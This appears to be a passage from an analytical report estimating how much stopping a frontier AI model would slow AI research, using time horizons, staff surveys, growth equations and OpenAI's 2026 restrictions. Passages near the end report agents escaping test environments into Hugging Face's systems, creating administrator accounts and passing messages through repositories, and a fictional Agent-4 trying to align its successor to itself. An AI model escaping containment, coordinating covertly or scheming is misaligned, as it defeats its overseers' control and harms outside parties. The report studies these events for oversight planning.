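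Some of this difference is expected. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a researcher's real task may depend on a large codebase and on last week's conversation. The people METR times are also new to the task, so they take longer than staff who know the project, which makes each task look longer. For a halt, it matters more whether the horizon is growing as fast on real work. The calculation from OpenAI's figures gives a doubling time of about five months between March and October. At that rate, a four-month-old model would keep 57% of the horizon, not far from the 46% on METR's trend.

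Naam argues that growth has been much slower than this at 80% success. The same calculation gives a similar result, with the 80% horizon rising only from 13 to 17 minutes. But this is weak evidence, because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes using only two numbers per month. If Naam is right, the main gain from a newer model is that it sometimes succeeds at longer tasks, and it adds little to the short tasks that researchers can hand over without checking.

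OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures do not isolate the change in ability. They would understate the improvement if researchers handed over harder problems as agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid hopeless requests. An agentic classifier also judged the outcomes in OpenAI's earlier data, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

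Estimating the effect of a halt from these results introduces another bias, whose direction is clearer. Between March and October, OpenAI also changed the software around its models, and its staff had seven more months of practice in using agents. OpenAI would keep the new software and the experience after a halt. March's model would probably do better with October's software and users than it did in March, so the difference between the dates overstates the difference between the models.

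The kind of work matters as much as its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. OpenAI has published rates by kind of work only for that period, so they don't show how much successive models differ on each kind. But a predecessor could fall further below the current model at monitoring, where the current model usually succeeds without help, than at writing serving code, where it usually doesn't.

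### Judgment about which experiments to run

All of these measures favour work that is quick to check. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several capability metrics and found it in three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Correct answers in those fields are easy to verify, so developers can use them for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. If so, successive models are closer together on that work than their time horizons suggest.

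*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research judgment, the choice of experiments. Models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so being a better programmer gave a model no advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

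At that rate, a model four months older than Opus 5.5 would be about 0.9 times as efficient as the best expert attempt. A lab that lost Opus 5.5 would go from a model that chose experiments better than the best of the recruited experts to one that chose them slightly worse. This loss is larger than it appears from the horizons alone, because a team has good reason to let the newer model choose experiments and much less reason to let the older one do so. However, the recruited experts may not be as good as a leading developer's own staff, and the comparison rests on only eight tasks.

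Models did much worse when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations for its own use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings are compatible with *TasteVal*, because there a model gets results back from each experiment and can correct its course, whereas the design of an evaluation has to satisfy an expert who knows what the field needs.

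### What staff say each model is worth

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about how much its models raise their productivity. For the Opus 4.6 system card, 16 staff estimated the increase compared with having no AI. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% (a factor of 2.52) and a median of 100% (a factor of 2). An informal Slack poll about Mythos Preview got 130 responses, with a geometric mean of about a factor of 4.

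The 2.52 for Opus 4.6 is an arithmetic mean, while the figure for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean. A few very high answers raise an arithmetic mean much more than a geometric one. If both figures were geometric means, the one for Opus 4.6 would be lower, perhaps near its median of 2, and the step to Mythos Preview would be about twofold instead of 1.6-fold.

The poll was also voluntary, offered a fixed list of answers, and included an example of 1.25 in the question, which may have anchored some staff. Anthropic itself said that quick reactions to such a question should not be expected to produce reliable figures. People who have just received a new model may also think mainly of the tasks it has made much faster, and only later notice the ones that now hold them up.

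Ryan Greenblatt thought the answers were far too high. In April, Greenblatt guessed that the labour uplift at Anthropic was about 1.3 with Opus 4.5 and 1.55 with Mythos Preview, but stressed that both numbers were rough. After talking to Anthropic employees, Greenblatt believed that those who had thought carefully about the question would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. METR's November assessment found more acceleration than Greenblatt had expected for the year, so the guesses for the spring's models may also be too low.

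The two sources give different estimates of how much AI helps, but similar estimates of the older model's share of that help. In the surveys, Opus 4.6 added 1.52 to a person's unaided productivity of 1 and Mythos Preview added 3, so the older model supplied about half of the gain. In Greenblatt's guesses, Opus 4.5 added 0.3 and Mythos Preview added 0.55, which puts the older model's share at 55%. The similarity is partly luck, because the older model differs between the sources and the survey share falls to a third if we use the median for Opus 4.6. These are shares of labour uplift, and the loss of research speed has to be calculated from them.

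METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script is the only controlled comparison, and recent models are especially strong on that kind of task. The pilot found a 1.8-fold speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, which is higher than the 1.2-fold increase in Greenblatt's guesses and close to the increase in the surveys. The difference between the two models would be smaller over a researcher's whole week, which also includes meetings, reading and waiting for results.

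### Where the older model fails entirely

Averages can hide tasks on which one model always succeeds and its predecessor never does. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that one generation of models never completed a test network and the next always did.

This kind of *threshold effect* changes what an older model can do as a fallback. If the model succeeds a quarter of the time on a task whose result is easy to check, researchers can run it four times and get at least one success about two-thirds of the time, provided the attempts are independent. Using the older model then takes more compute and some extra time. If the model never succeeds, more attempts don't help and a person has to do the work.

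METR's data suggest that repeated attempts at the same task are often far from independent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even near a model's horizon, repeated attempts help with only some tasks.

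Success rates on some AI research tasks do jump abruptly from one model to the next. METR investigated why public tasks raised Opus 4.6's time horizon so much and found that nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research problems. The table gives the success rates on the four problems that Opus 4.5 did not always complete.

| Research task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
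| Training a small language model to chat, by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Getting a model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting how a larger training run will behave from small ones | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model with damaged embeddings (its numerical codes for words) | 50% | 100% |

A researcher who went back from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.5 would have lost the first of these entirely, but could have recovered part of the loss on the other three through repeated attempts.

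Part of the abruptness may come from the scoring. These are optimisation problems, in which a solution can be slightly better or worse, but METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail. Two models whose work is almost equally good can therefore score 0% and 100%, if one always finishes just below the pass mark and the other just above it. METR took the result mainly as a sign of how much a few tasks can change a horizon. In the UK institute's test, by contrast, a model that fails to complete the network has not done the job.

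OpenAI's success rates rose by about 20 percentage points in seven months. We would expect the average to rise gradually like this even if models became able to do each task suddenly, with different tasks becoming possible at different times. A halt would then affect researchers unevenly. Someone whose project depends on a task that only the newest model can do would have to do it themselves, while a colleague who uses agents to monitor training runs might hardly notice.

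Based on METR's evidence, no public model can yet design a useful evaluation. People still do that work, so stopping a current model would not affect it. Stopping the first model that could do it would have a much larger effect, because no earlier model could take over.

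## Calculating research speed with a weaker model

Calculating how much research slows when labour uplift falls requires an equation for how labour and computing power combine. Ryan Greenblatt gives a simple one in an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Its constants are guesses, but the share of research speed retained depends on them much less than the speeds themselves do.

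### From labour uplift to speed

Greenblatt starts with a case that has an easy answer. If employees worked X times faster and also had X times as much experiment compute, software progress would be X times faster. If only one of the two increases, software progress speeds up by less:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes software progress 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast. Doubling experiment compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast.

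Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software. The other third comes from growth in training compute, which the uplift leaves unchanged. If w is software's share and experiment compute stays the same, the overall speed relative to having no AI help is:

speed = (1 − w) + w × uplift^0.55

A labour uplift of 4 makes software progress 4^0.55, or 2.14, times as fast. Two-thirds of that is 1.43, and adding the unchanged third gives a speed of 1.76, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75. An uplift of 5.3 gives a speed of 2. We calculate the residual speed after a halt by putting the fallback model's uplift into the same formula.

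### Three cases

The table applies the formula to the survey figures for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, to Greenblatt's guesses for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5, and to an invented case with a much higher uplift.

| Case | Uplift before and after | Speed before | Residual speed | Loss of speed | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's surveys | 4 → 2.52 | 1.76 | 1.44 | 18% | 58% |
| Greenblatt's guesses | 1.55 → 1.3 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 7% | 57% |
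| Illustration | 10 → 4 | 2.70 | 1.76 | 35% | 45% |

The first two cases have almost the same retained share, but the halt would slow a developer more under the survey figures than under Greenblatt's guesses. With the survey figures, a year's worth of unaided progress takes 6.8 months before the halt and 8.3 months after it. With Greenblatt's guesses, the same progress takes a little over 10 months before the halt and about three weeks longer after it.

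The survey case probably overstates research speed with the older model, because 2.52 is an arithmetic mean. Anthropic reports that the median answer for Mythos Preview was also about 4, so Opus 4.6's median of 2 is a fairer comparison. Using that median gives a residual speed of 1.31 and a retained share of 41%.

The surveys also asked about output, which isn't the same as labour uplift. Someone who produces four times as much with AI may be spending part of the day on work that wouldn't be worth doing without it. If staff overstate their uplift with both models, the true speeds are lower than those in the table. The retained share may hardly change, though, since the surveys and Greenblatt's much lower guesses give similar results.

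### How much the constants matter

Software's share of progress, w, cancels out of the retained share:

retained share = (fallback's uplift^0.55 − 1) ÷ (stopped model's uplift^0.55 − 1)

This helps because w is hard to measure. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change those estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to ten each year, and cites growth in training compute of four to five times a year. Adding these as growth rates gives software a share of about 42% to 60%, somewhat below Greenblatt's two-thirds. At 42%, the speeds in the survey case would be 1.48 before the halt and 1.28 after it, and the retained share would still be 58%.

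The exponents matter more. Greenblatt considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. In the survey case, with an exponent of 0.3, research speed falls from 1.34 to 1.21, and 62% of the speedup is retained. With an exponent of 0.7, it falls from 2.09 to 1.61, and 56% is retained. For any exponent between 0 and 1, the retained share stays between 51% and 67%. The formula is therefore much better at estimating this share than at estimating the research speed before the stop.

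### Why progress falls less than labour

In the survey case, labour uplift falls by 37%, but software progress falls by only 22% and overall progress by only 18%, because the halt doesn't reduce experiment compute or the growth of training runs.

Each additional unit of uplift also adds less speed. Going from no help to an uplift of 4 adds 0.76 to the speed, or about 0.25 per unit of uplift. Going from 4 to 10 adds about 0.16 per unit. A halt removes the last units, which add the least speed. In the illustrative case, the fallback provides a third of the stopped model's gain in labour but 45% of its gain in speed.

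A developer could also make up for lost labour with compute. It would need 76% more experiment compute to offset the whole drop from 4 to 2.52. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, and at that rate the increase would take about six months. But the developer would have had those chips even without the halt, so it would only regain its earlier research effort, which is less than it would otherwise have reached.

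The chips that a halt frees are available much sooner. If they increased experiment compute by 10%, the residual speed in the survey case would be 1.49 instead of 1.44, and the retained share would be 64%. But the fallback model also needs chips, and could need more than the stopped model did.

### If labour and compute can't replace each other

Greenblatt's equation assumes that, within reason, more of one input can always make up for less of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a more general equation, in which the *elasticity of substitution* sets how easily compute and labour replace each other. When the elasticity is 1, this becomes a Cobb-Douglas equation, the kind Greenblatt uses. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements, so a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute.

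At an elasticity of 0, the scarcer input alone determines the pace. Kwa, who asks the same question about coding and the rest of a researcher's job, compares this case to left and right shoes. The effect of a halt then depends on which input is scarce. If a developer has only enough compute to test the ideas its staff could produce without AI, a halt doesn't slow software progress, because the strongest model wasn't speeding it up. If the developer has expanded its experiment compute fourfold to keep up with an uplift of 4, the drop in uplift to 2.52 cuts software progress by 37% and leaves 37% of the experiment compute idle.

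An elasticity of 0.5 is less extreme. With Greenblatt's weights, and with only as much compute as suited staff without AI, the equation becomes:

software speed = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ uplift + 0.45)

An uplift of 4 then speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.70, and an uplift of 2.52 by a factor of 1.50, so 71% of the speedup remains after the halt. The factor cannot exceed 2.22, however large the uplift. Because AI adds less to research speed when compute is scarce, stopping the strongest model also reduces that speed less.

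METR expected no significant shortage of experiment compute at Anthropic. If that is right, and labour and compute are complements, Anthropic's loss of software progress would be closer to its loss of labour than the table suggests.

No one has measured the elasticity well. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They suggest that developers could give teams random amounts of labour and compute, or more cheaply ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Greenblatt thinks Cobb-Douglas is closer to the truth, at least for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

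### Running more copies of the older model

Staff could try to make up for the lower uplift by running more copies of the fallback model. Cunningham and colleagues model AI labour as the number of copies multiplied by a factor for their quality. Using a 2023 study of how far extra computation can replace a better model, they estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to running between 16% and 35% more copies. Matching a model eight points better, about the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's similar index, would take between 3.3 and 11 times as many copies. A developer with spare chips might be able to run the lower number. But the estimate is old and combines studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

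There is also a more basic objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that a model like this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. More copies speed up only the first kind. When those tasks are almost free, the others hold everything back. If a is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the most research labour that unlimited copies can provide, as a multiple of what people do alone, is:

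ceiling = (1 ÷ (1 − a))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. At that value, labour uplift has a ceiling of about 10.5 for a model that can do 60% of the tasks and 5.9 for one that can do 50%. A developer that had reached an uplift of 8 with the 60% model could not reach it again with any number of copies of the 50% model. More copies still help below the ceiling, so the limit matters most to a developer that already runs very many agents.

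### From a doubled pace back to the uplift behind it

Ajeya Cotra's estimate works in the opposite direction, from an observed speed to the labour uplift that would explain it. Cotra starts with the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic. If training compute has not grown faster, the whole acceleration must come from software, which Cotra estimates would have to progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Greenblatt's weights give 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

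Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. The labour uplift is therefore the square of the software speedup, which gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9. The higher figure of about 10 for the present is a guess that allows for several months of faster progress, and Cotra thinks much higher or lower figures are also plausible.

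Other estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace differ mainly in their assumptions about how much compute limits research. Greenblatt discusses one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and one from Anthropic, which said doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed.

| Estimate | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|
| Kwa, for software progress alone | 3.5 |
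| Greenblatt | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understands its model | about 8 |
| Cotra, when the acceleration starts | 4 to 9 |
| Cotra, after several months of acceleration | about 10 |
| Anthropic, if its poll measured labour uplift | about 40 |

Anthropic's figure implies a labour exponent of about 0.25 in the formula above, which is below the range Greenblatt considers plausible. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic either has a much more conservative model of its own or doesn't think its poll measured labour uplift.

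Cotra's figure may also be too high because it credits AI with most of the doubling. With the corrected baseline, Anthropic's speed is only about 1.7 using METR's split and 1.3 using Tadepalli's. Greenblatt's formula then gives labour uplifts of about 3.5 and 1.9, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Kwa's central estimate, which counts only the help from coding agents, is about 2.5. The survey case is therefore a better guide to a halt in late 2026 than the illustrative drop from 10 to 4, which assumes that AI caused nearly all of the acceleration and that the remaining improvements have become much harder.

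### Ideas become harder to find

Researchers can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. The standard economic model describes this with an equation for the growth rate of a technology:

growth rate ∝ (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

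Here λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder. For years, developers kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips. Faster progress raises the level of technology sooner, so the same research effort produces a lower growth rate.

Greenblatt's formula leaves this out, which is why it gives a speed of 2.70 for an uplift of 10, while Cotra thinks an uplift of 10 now only doubles the pace. If both are right, a software improvement takes about 42% more effort than it would have without the acceleration. The table applies that increase to a predecessor with an uplift of 5.3 and to staff with no AI.

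| Help available | Speed before the increase in difficulty | Speed now |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model (uplift 10) | 2.70 | 2.00 |
| Predecessor (uplift 5.3) | 2.00 | 1.51 |
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When the predecessor was new, it doubled the pace of progress. A developer that went back to it after a halt would get only about 1.5 times the old pace, even though the model is as good as ever and the staff use it just as well. Estimating residual speed from how fast the developer improved when it last relied on that model therefore overstates it. The retained share doesn't have this problem if we measure all three speeds at the same date. It is 59% in both columns because the added difficulty slows software progress equally with and without AI.

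The fallback's contribution would also keep shrinking during a long halt, because its ability is fixed and each improvement researchers make with it leaves a harder one to find.

How much progress a long halt prevents also depends on how fast progress would have been without it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each new model would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. If each point increases research effort by 15%, the added effort is just enough to produce the next improvement of that size as quickly as the last. Below 15%, progress slows unless the developer adds people or chips.

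Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase since early 2025 is about 9% per point, using the survey's factor of 4, which they think is too high. They also believe the increase per point has been growing. METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose, and the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress is its most uncertain part. Tadepalli's model, which uses other data, produces self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. If Cunningham and colleagues are right about the present, a developer that kept its strongest model would still need more people and chips to maintain its pace. If the increase per point passes the threshold, a developer without a halt would keep increasing its lead over one limited to a fixed fallback.

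The 9% figure also gives an estimate of how much a halt would slow research when two models have similar scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Going back to Opus 4.7 would lower an uplift of 4 to about 3.7, keeping 91% of the speedup.

### Close to full automation

The gap between one AI model and the next could matter far more when AI can do nearly all of the research. In Tadepalli's model, the ceiling on research labour depends on the share of tasks that still need people, and this share can halve from one AI model to the next. The table compares pairs of AI models for which this share differs by ten percentage points.

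| Share of tasks AI can do (older → newer model) | Ceiling on research labour (older → newer model) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 1.3 → 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% → 60% | 5.9 → 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 80% → 90% | 62 → 366 | 5.9 |

No developer would reach the highest ceilings, because they assume unlimited computing power to run the models. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. The figures are too large for Greenblatt's equation, which Greenblatt trusts only within a thirtyfold range. Still, the ratios suggest that a retained share of about half, calculated from 2026 models, may not apply to later ones.

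Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that fully automating AI research would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If a developer lost such a system and went back to a model with a labour uplift of 10, software progress would be 3.5 times as fast by Greenblatt's equation. That means 36% of the added speed would remain at Forethought's median estimate, and 8% at the upper end. The lower end of Forethought's range cannot be right if the equation is, because full automation would then give a smaller speedup (2) than the older model (3.5).

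Research could still move very fast if only a small share of the speedup remained. In that example, if the halt removed 92% of the speedup, overall progress would continue at 2.7 times the unaided pace, which is faster than METR's estimate for Anthropic today.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a halt of this kind in a fictional scenario with two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Its authors aimed to predict accurately and say the scenario is not a recommendation. By mid-2027 in the scenario, Agent-2 and Agent-3 have made the leading American developer's progress ten times faster, which leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. According to a summary by the forum user stanislavkrym, Agent-4 tries to align its successor to itself and is caught. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 loses its shared memory and its ability to coordinate, and the developer eventually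 returns to an older system.

If that older system still supported the tenfold multiplier, and the multiplier applied to software, overall progress would be seven times as fast as unaided progress, so a year's worth would take less than two months. The scenario is evidence only of what its authors found plausible, but Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

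## Falling back on the developer's own earlier models

A developer that falls back on the stopped model's predecessor already has the software to run it and staff who used it every day until a few months ago. It doesn't have to sign a contract with another company or send it confidential code. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, for example, it was already selling the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

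The predecessor's labour uplift, which goes into the residual-speed formula, can still rise after the halt. Staff can adapt their tools to the older model and run more copies of it. They can also keep using what the stopped model produced.

### Adapting prompts, tools and checks

A coding agent is a model inside a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, stores its notes and controls what it sees at each step. Fortune (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a particularly powerful one. A better harness probably won't help that much with research, because research is far messier than a puzzle game.

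After a halt, the developer still has its harness, but staff have tuned it to a model they can no longer use. Instructions that were clear enough for the stopped model may be too vague for the older one. Staff may have to split long assignments into shorter ones and add tests between them. Wherever the stopped model checked other agents' work, staff need another reviewer.

Some fixes are quick. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings. One lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condenses a long history so that the model can continue.

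### Replacing quality with more attempts

A developer with spare chips can give the older model several attempts at each task. Measurements of how many attempts it takes to match a newer model on real research are scarce, but the success rates in EconoTimes allow a rough calculation. If a model succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

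1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to OpenAI's agents from March 2026 and compares them with a single attempt by October's.

| Estimated human effort | October, one attempt | March, one attempt | March, two attempts | March, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 23% | 41% | 54% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 13% | 24% | 34% |

Three attempts by the March agents do about as well as one attempt by the October agents, or better. On these figures, a developer could make up for losing seven months of improvement by tripling the cost of running its agents.

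That is close to the best case for the older model, because it assumes that every task in a band is equally hard for it and each new attempt has the same chance of success. If March's agents instead always succeeded on 11.5% of the shorter tasks, succeeded a third of the time on another 34.5%, and never succeeded on the rest, their average success rate would still be 23%. But three attempts at each task would solve only 36% of them, and ten would solve 45%. METR's results for GPT-5 look more like this second case, since it always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

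The comparison also gives the newer model only one attempt at each task. If researchers had been running it three times per task, they would have had at least one success 84% of the time on the shorter tasks, under the same generous assumption. The older model would need about seven attempts to match that.

Somebody also has to find out which attempt succeeded. When a person does the checking, the staff time spent on each success is:

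time to check one attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and checking an attempt takes half an hour. At a success rate of 46%, the researcher spends an average of 1 hour 5 minutes checking attempts for each success. At 23%, it takes 2 hours 10 minutes, which is not much better than doing the task by hand. More chips don't help here, because running more copies doesn't change the checking time per success. An automatic test brings that time close to zero, so extra copies are most useful for jobs such as making training code faster, where a program can measure the result.

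### Long chains of work

Many research projects consist of steps that each depend on the last. If a project has ten steps, and the newer model gets each one right 95% of the time and the older model 90%, then the newer model working alone completes the project about 60% of the time and the older one about 35%.

How much extra computing the older model needs depends on when its work can be tested. If a test catches each mistake as it happens and the model can retry that step once, it finishes 90% of projects with about a tenth more computing. If only the final result can be tested, the model needs a little over two complete runs to match the newer model's 60% completion rate. Without any test, about 35 of every hundred runs produce a correct report, but nobody can tell which ones.

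A choice of research direction is hard to test quickly, because the results may take months. Staff could ask many copies of the earlier model and follow the majority. This works when the copies make different mistakes, but copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If the stopped model had better judgment about what to try next, voting among copies of its predecessor can't make up the difference.

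Staff can also let the older model work longer on a single attempt, which helps if the model can notice its own mistakes. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI had given a few staff a model trained for long-running tasks, and it paused their access after seeing kinds of failure that its tests had missed. A developer that makes up for a halt with much longer runs could bring back some of the risk the halt was meant to remove.

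### Where the extra chips would come from

If the two models need the same amount of compute to run, the chips that ran the stopped model can run an equal number of copies of its predecessor. Those copies can make the first attempt at each task, but the developer would need other chips for additional attempts.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes 3.3 to 11 times as many copies of a weaker model to match one that is eight index points better. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of inference a day in October, which would rise to roughly $7,900 to $26,400 at the same price per copy. The lower figure is realistic, since the top tenth of researchers already used more than $7,000 a day in August. The higher figure is more than Udinmwen reports for even the heaviest users, and a developer would have to pay it for the median researcher. Both figures would be lower if the earlier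 model were smaller and therefore cheaper to run.

Monitoring also adds compute overhead, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, so going back from Astra to Sol would not avoid it.

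The developer could take the remaining chips from experiments, but that would trade one research input for the other. Chips that had been training or testing the stopped model are a better source because a full halt ends that work anyway.

### What the stopped model leaves behind

After a halt, the developer keeps the progress it made with the stopped model. In the survey case from the previous section, research runs at 1.76 times the unaided pace with the strongest model and 1.44 times with its predecessor. If staff had used the stronger model for four months before the halt, they would have gained an extra 1.3 months' worth of unaided progress compared with using the predecessor. That 1.3 months' worth of progress would take staff nearly four weeks with the predecessor.

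This progress includes the code and the results of experiments, including failed ones, so nobody has to repeat them. A model's misbehaviour can also be useful afterwards. For example, OpenAI used the failures of its long-running model to build new evaluations.

The stopped model's outputs can also become training data. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, often a smaller one, to imitate a stronger model's answers. The trained model can pick up much of the stronger model's skill at the kinds of task those answers cover, but less of its other skills. After a halt, a developer could train its fallback this way on stored outputs, unless the halt order covered those too. A developer that saw the halt coming would have a reason to collect as many outputs as possible beforehand.

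In July 2026, OpenAI shut down an unreleased research model and models related to it after agents it was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research model was responsible for most of the intrusion. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it shut down all work on that family of models and locked their weights by July 23. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more saved version, which had seen little use.

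OpenAI took six more days to find that version, even though it had full access to its own systems and every reason to be thorough. The search would probably be harder for an outside inspector. Stopping the model can't have slowed research much, because few staff had ever used it.

If a developer stops a model because it no longer trusts the model, the work left behind is less useful. On July 20 alone, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to pass messages. It also began to rebuild a whole cluster of machines. This was cleanup after an attack. Ordinary research code may be harmless, but staff would still have to check it. The earlier model would do much of the reading, and it might miss something that a more capable model had hidden. Staff would have much less reason to doubt the stopped model's work if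 the developer had halted it over its potential for misuse, with no sign that it had misbehaved.

### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August

OpenAI restricted its research several times in 2026, and some work continued each time.

| Date | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| From July 20 | The container service for training, and frontier-model runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Runs on a more limited path, which OpenAI restored fairly quickly, then other work as staff cleared it |
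| July 23 to 29 | All work with one research model and its relatives | Work with other models, under the July 20 restrictions |
| Two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research, and runs to test new safeguards |
| From August 7 | Work with Astra outside higher-security environments | Work with Astra inside them, and work with other models |
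| September 20 to October 1 | At first one training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT, sales to outside developers, and tests of the new defences |

The two-week pause applied to only one stage of training on one group of models. When OpenAI announced it, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations were under way. Many Astra projects were also waiting to move to the more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Such a restriction can therefore slow capabilities work more than safety work if the developer gives safety work priority.

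OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards caused great cost and delays to frontier research, but it doesn't quantify either. The delay would not have been visible in release dates at first. SmarterX quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as still expecting "great new models soon", with the effect coming in later releases. Astra began to reach the public about two weeks after the announcement.

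Staff still had some access to Astra after the August 7 restriction. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes isolated test environments and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, which implies that OpenAI had not banned that use.

### Where the chips went after August 7

The best data on how a developer adjusts come from the week after that restriction. According to OpenAI, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. In number of chips, the rise made up for about 85% of the fall.

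OpenAI doesn't give the size of either group, but the percentages determine it. If Astra-class models had a share a of the chips before August 7, then:

0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

This gives an a of about 25%. In one week, Astra-class work fell from about 25% to 10% of the original chip total, and work on other models rose from 75% to 88%. Only about 2% of the chips were no longer counted.

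OpenAI interprets this as substitution and says it fits researchers' reports of finding other uses for the chips. The speed of the change supports that interpretation. But OpenAI was also allowing paused projects to resume one by one that summer, so some of the increase may have come from those projects.

The starting point was also unusual, because Astra-class work had already been cut back since July 20 and most of what remained, measured by chips, was testing safety and security improvements. Some of the 59.2% fall may reflect tests that had finished. The fall isn't a good guide to what happens when a developer has to drop its main capabilities research at short notice.

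Chips moved to other models are also probably less useful there, since researchers could have used them that way before August 7 and chose Astra instead. If an hour of computing on the other models produced half as much useful work as an hour on Astra, the week's loss of useful work was about 14% instead of 2%. Some findings, such as a better training method, carry over from one model to another, so the true loss may be between 2% and 14%, but work on Astra's own behaviour can't be moved to another model.

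These figures also count only chips in reinforcement learning workloads, not research results or the help staff got from agents. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, the month of the restriction, which suggests that the researchers who could still work had enough things to try. But a researcher whose projects were all on hold would not count as active, so a pause could remove people from the average without lowering it. The average also counts an experiment on a small model as much as one on Astra.

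Developers can also move staff between projects. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its own models escaped from test environments. Anthropic also froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training.

### The September pause

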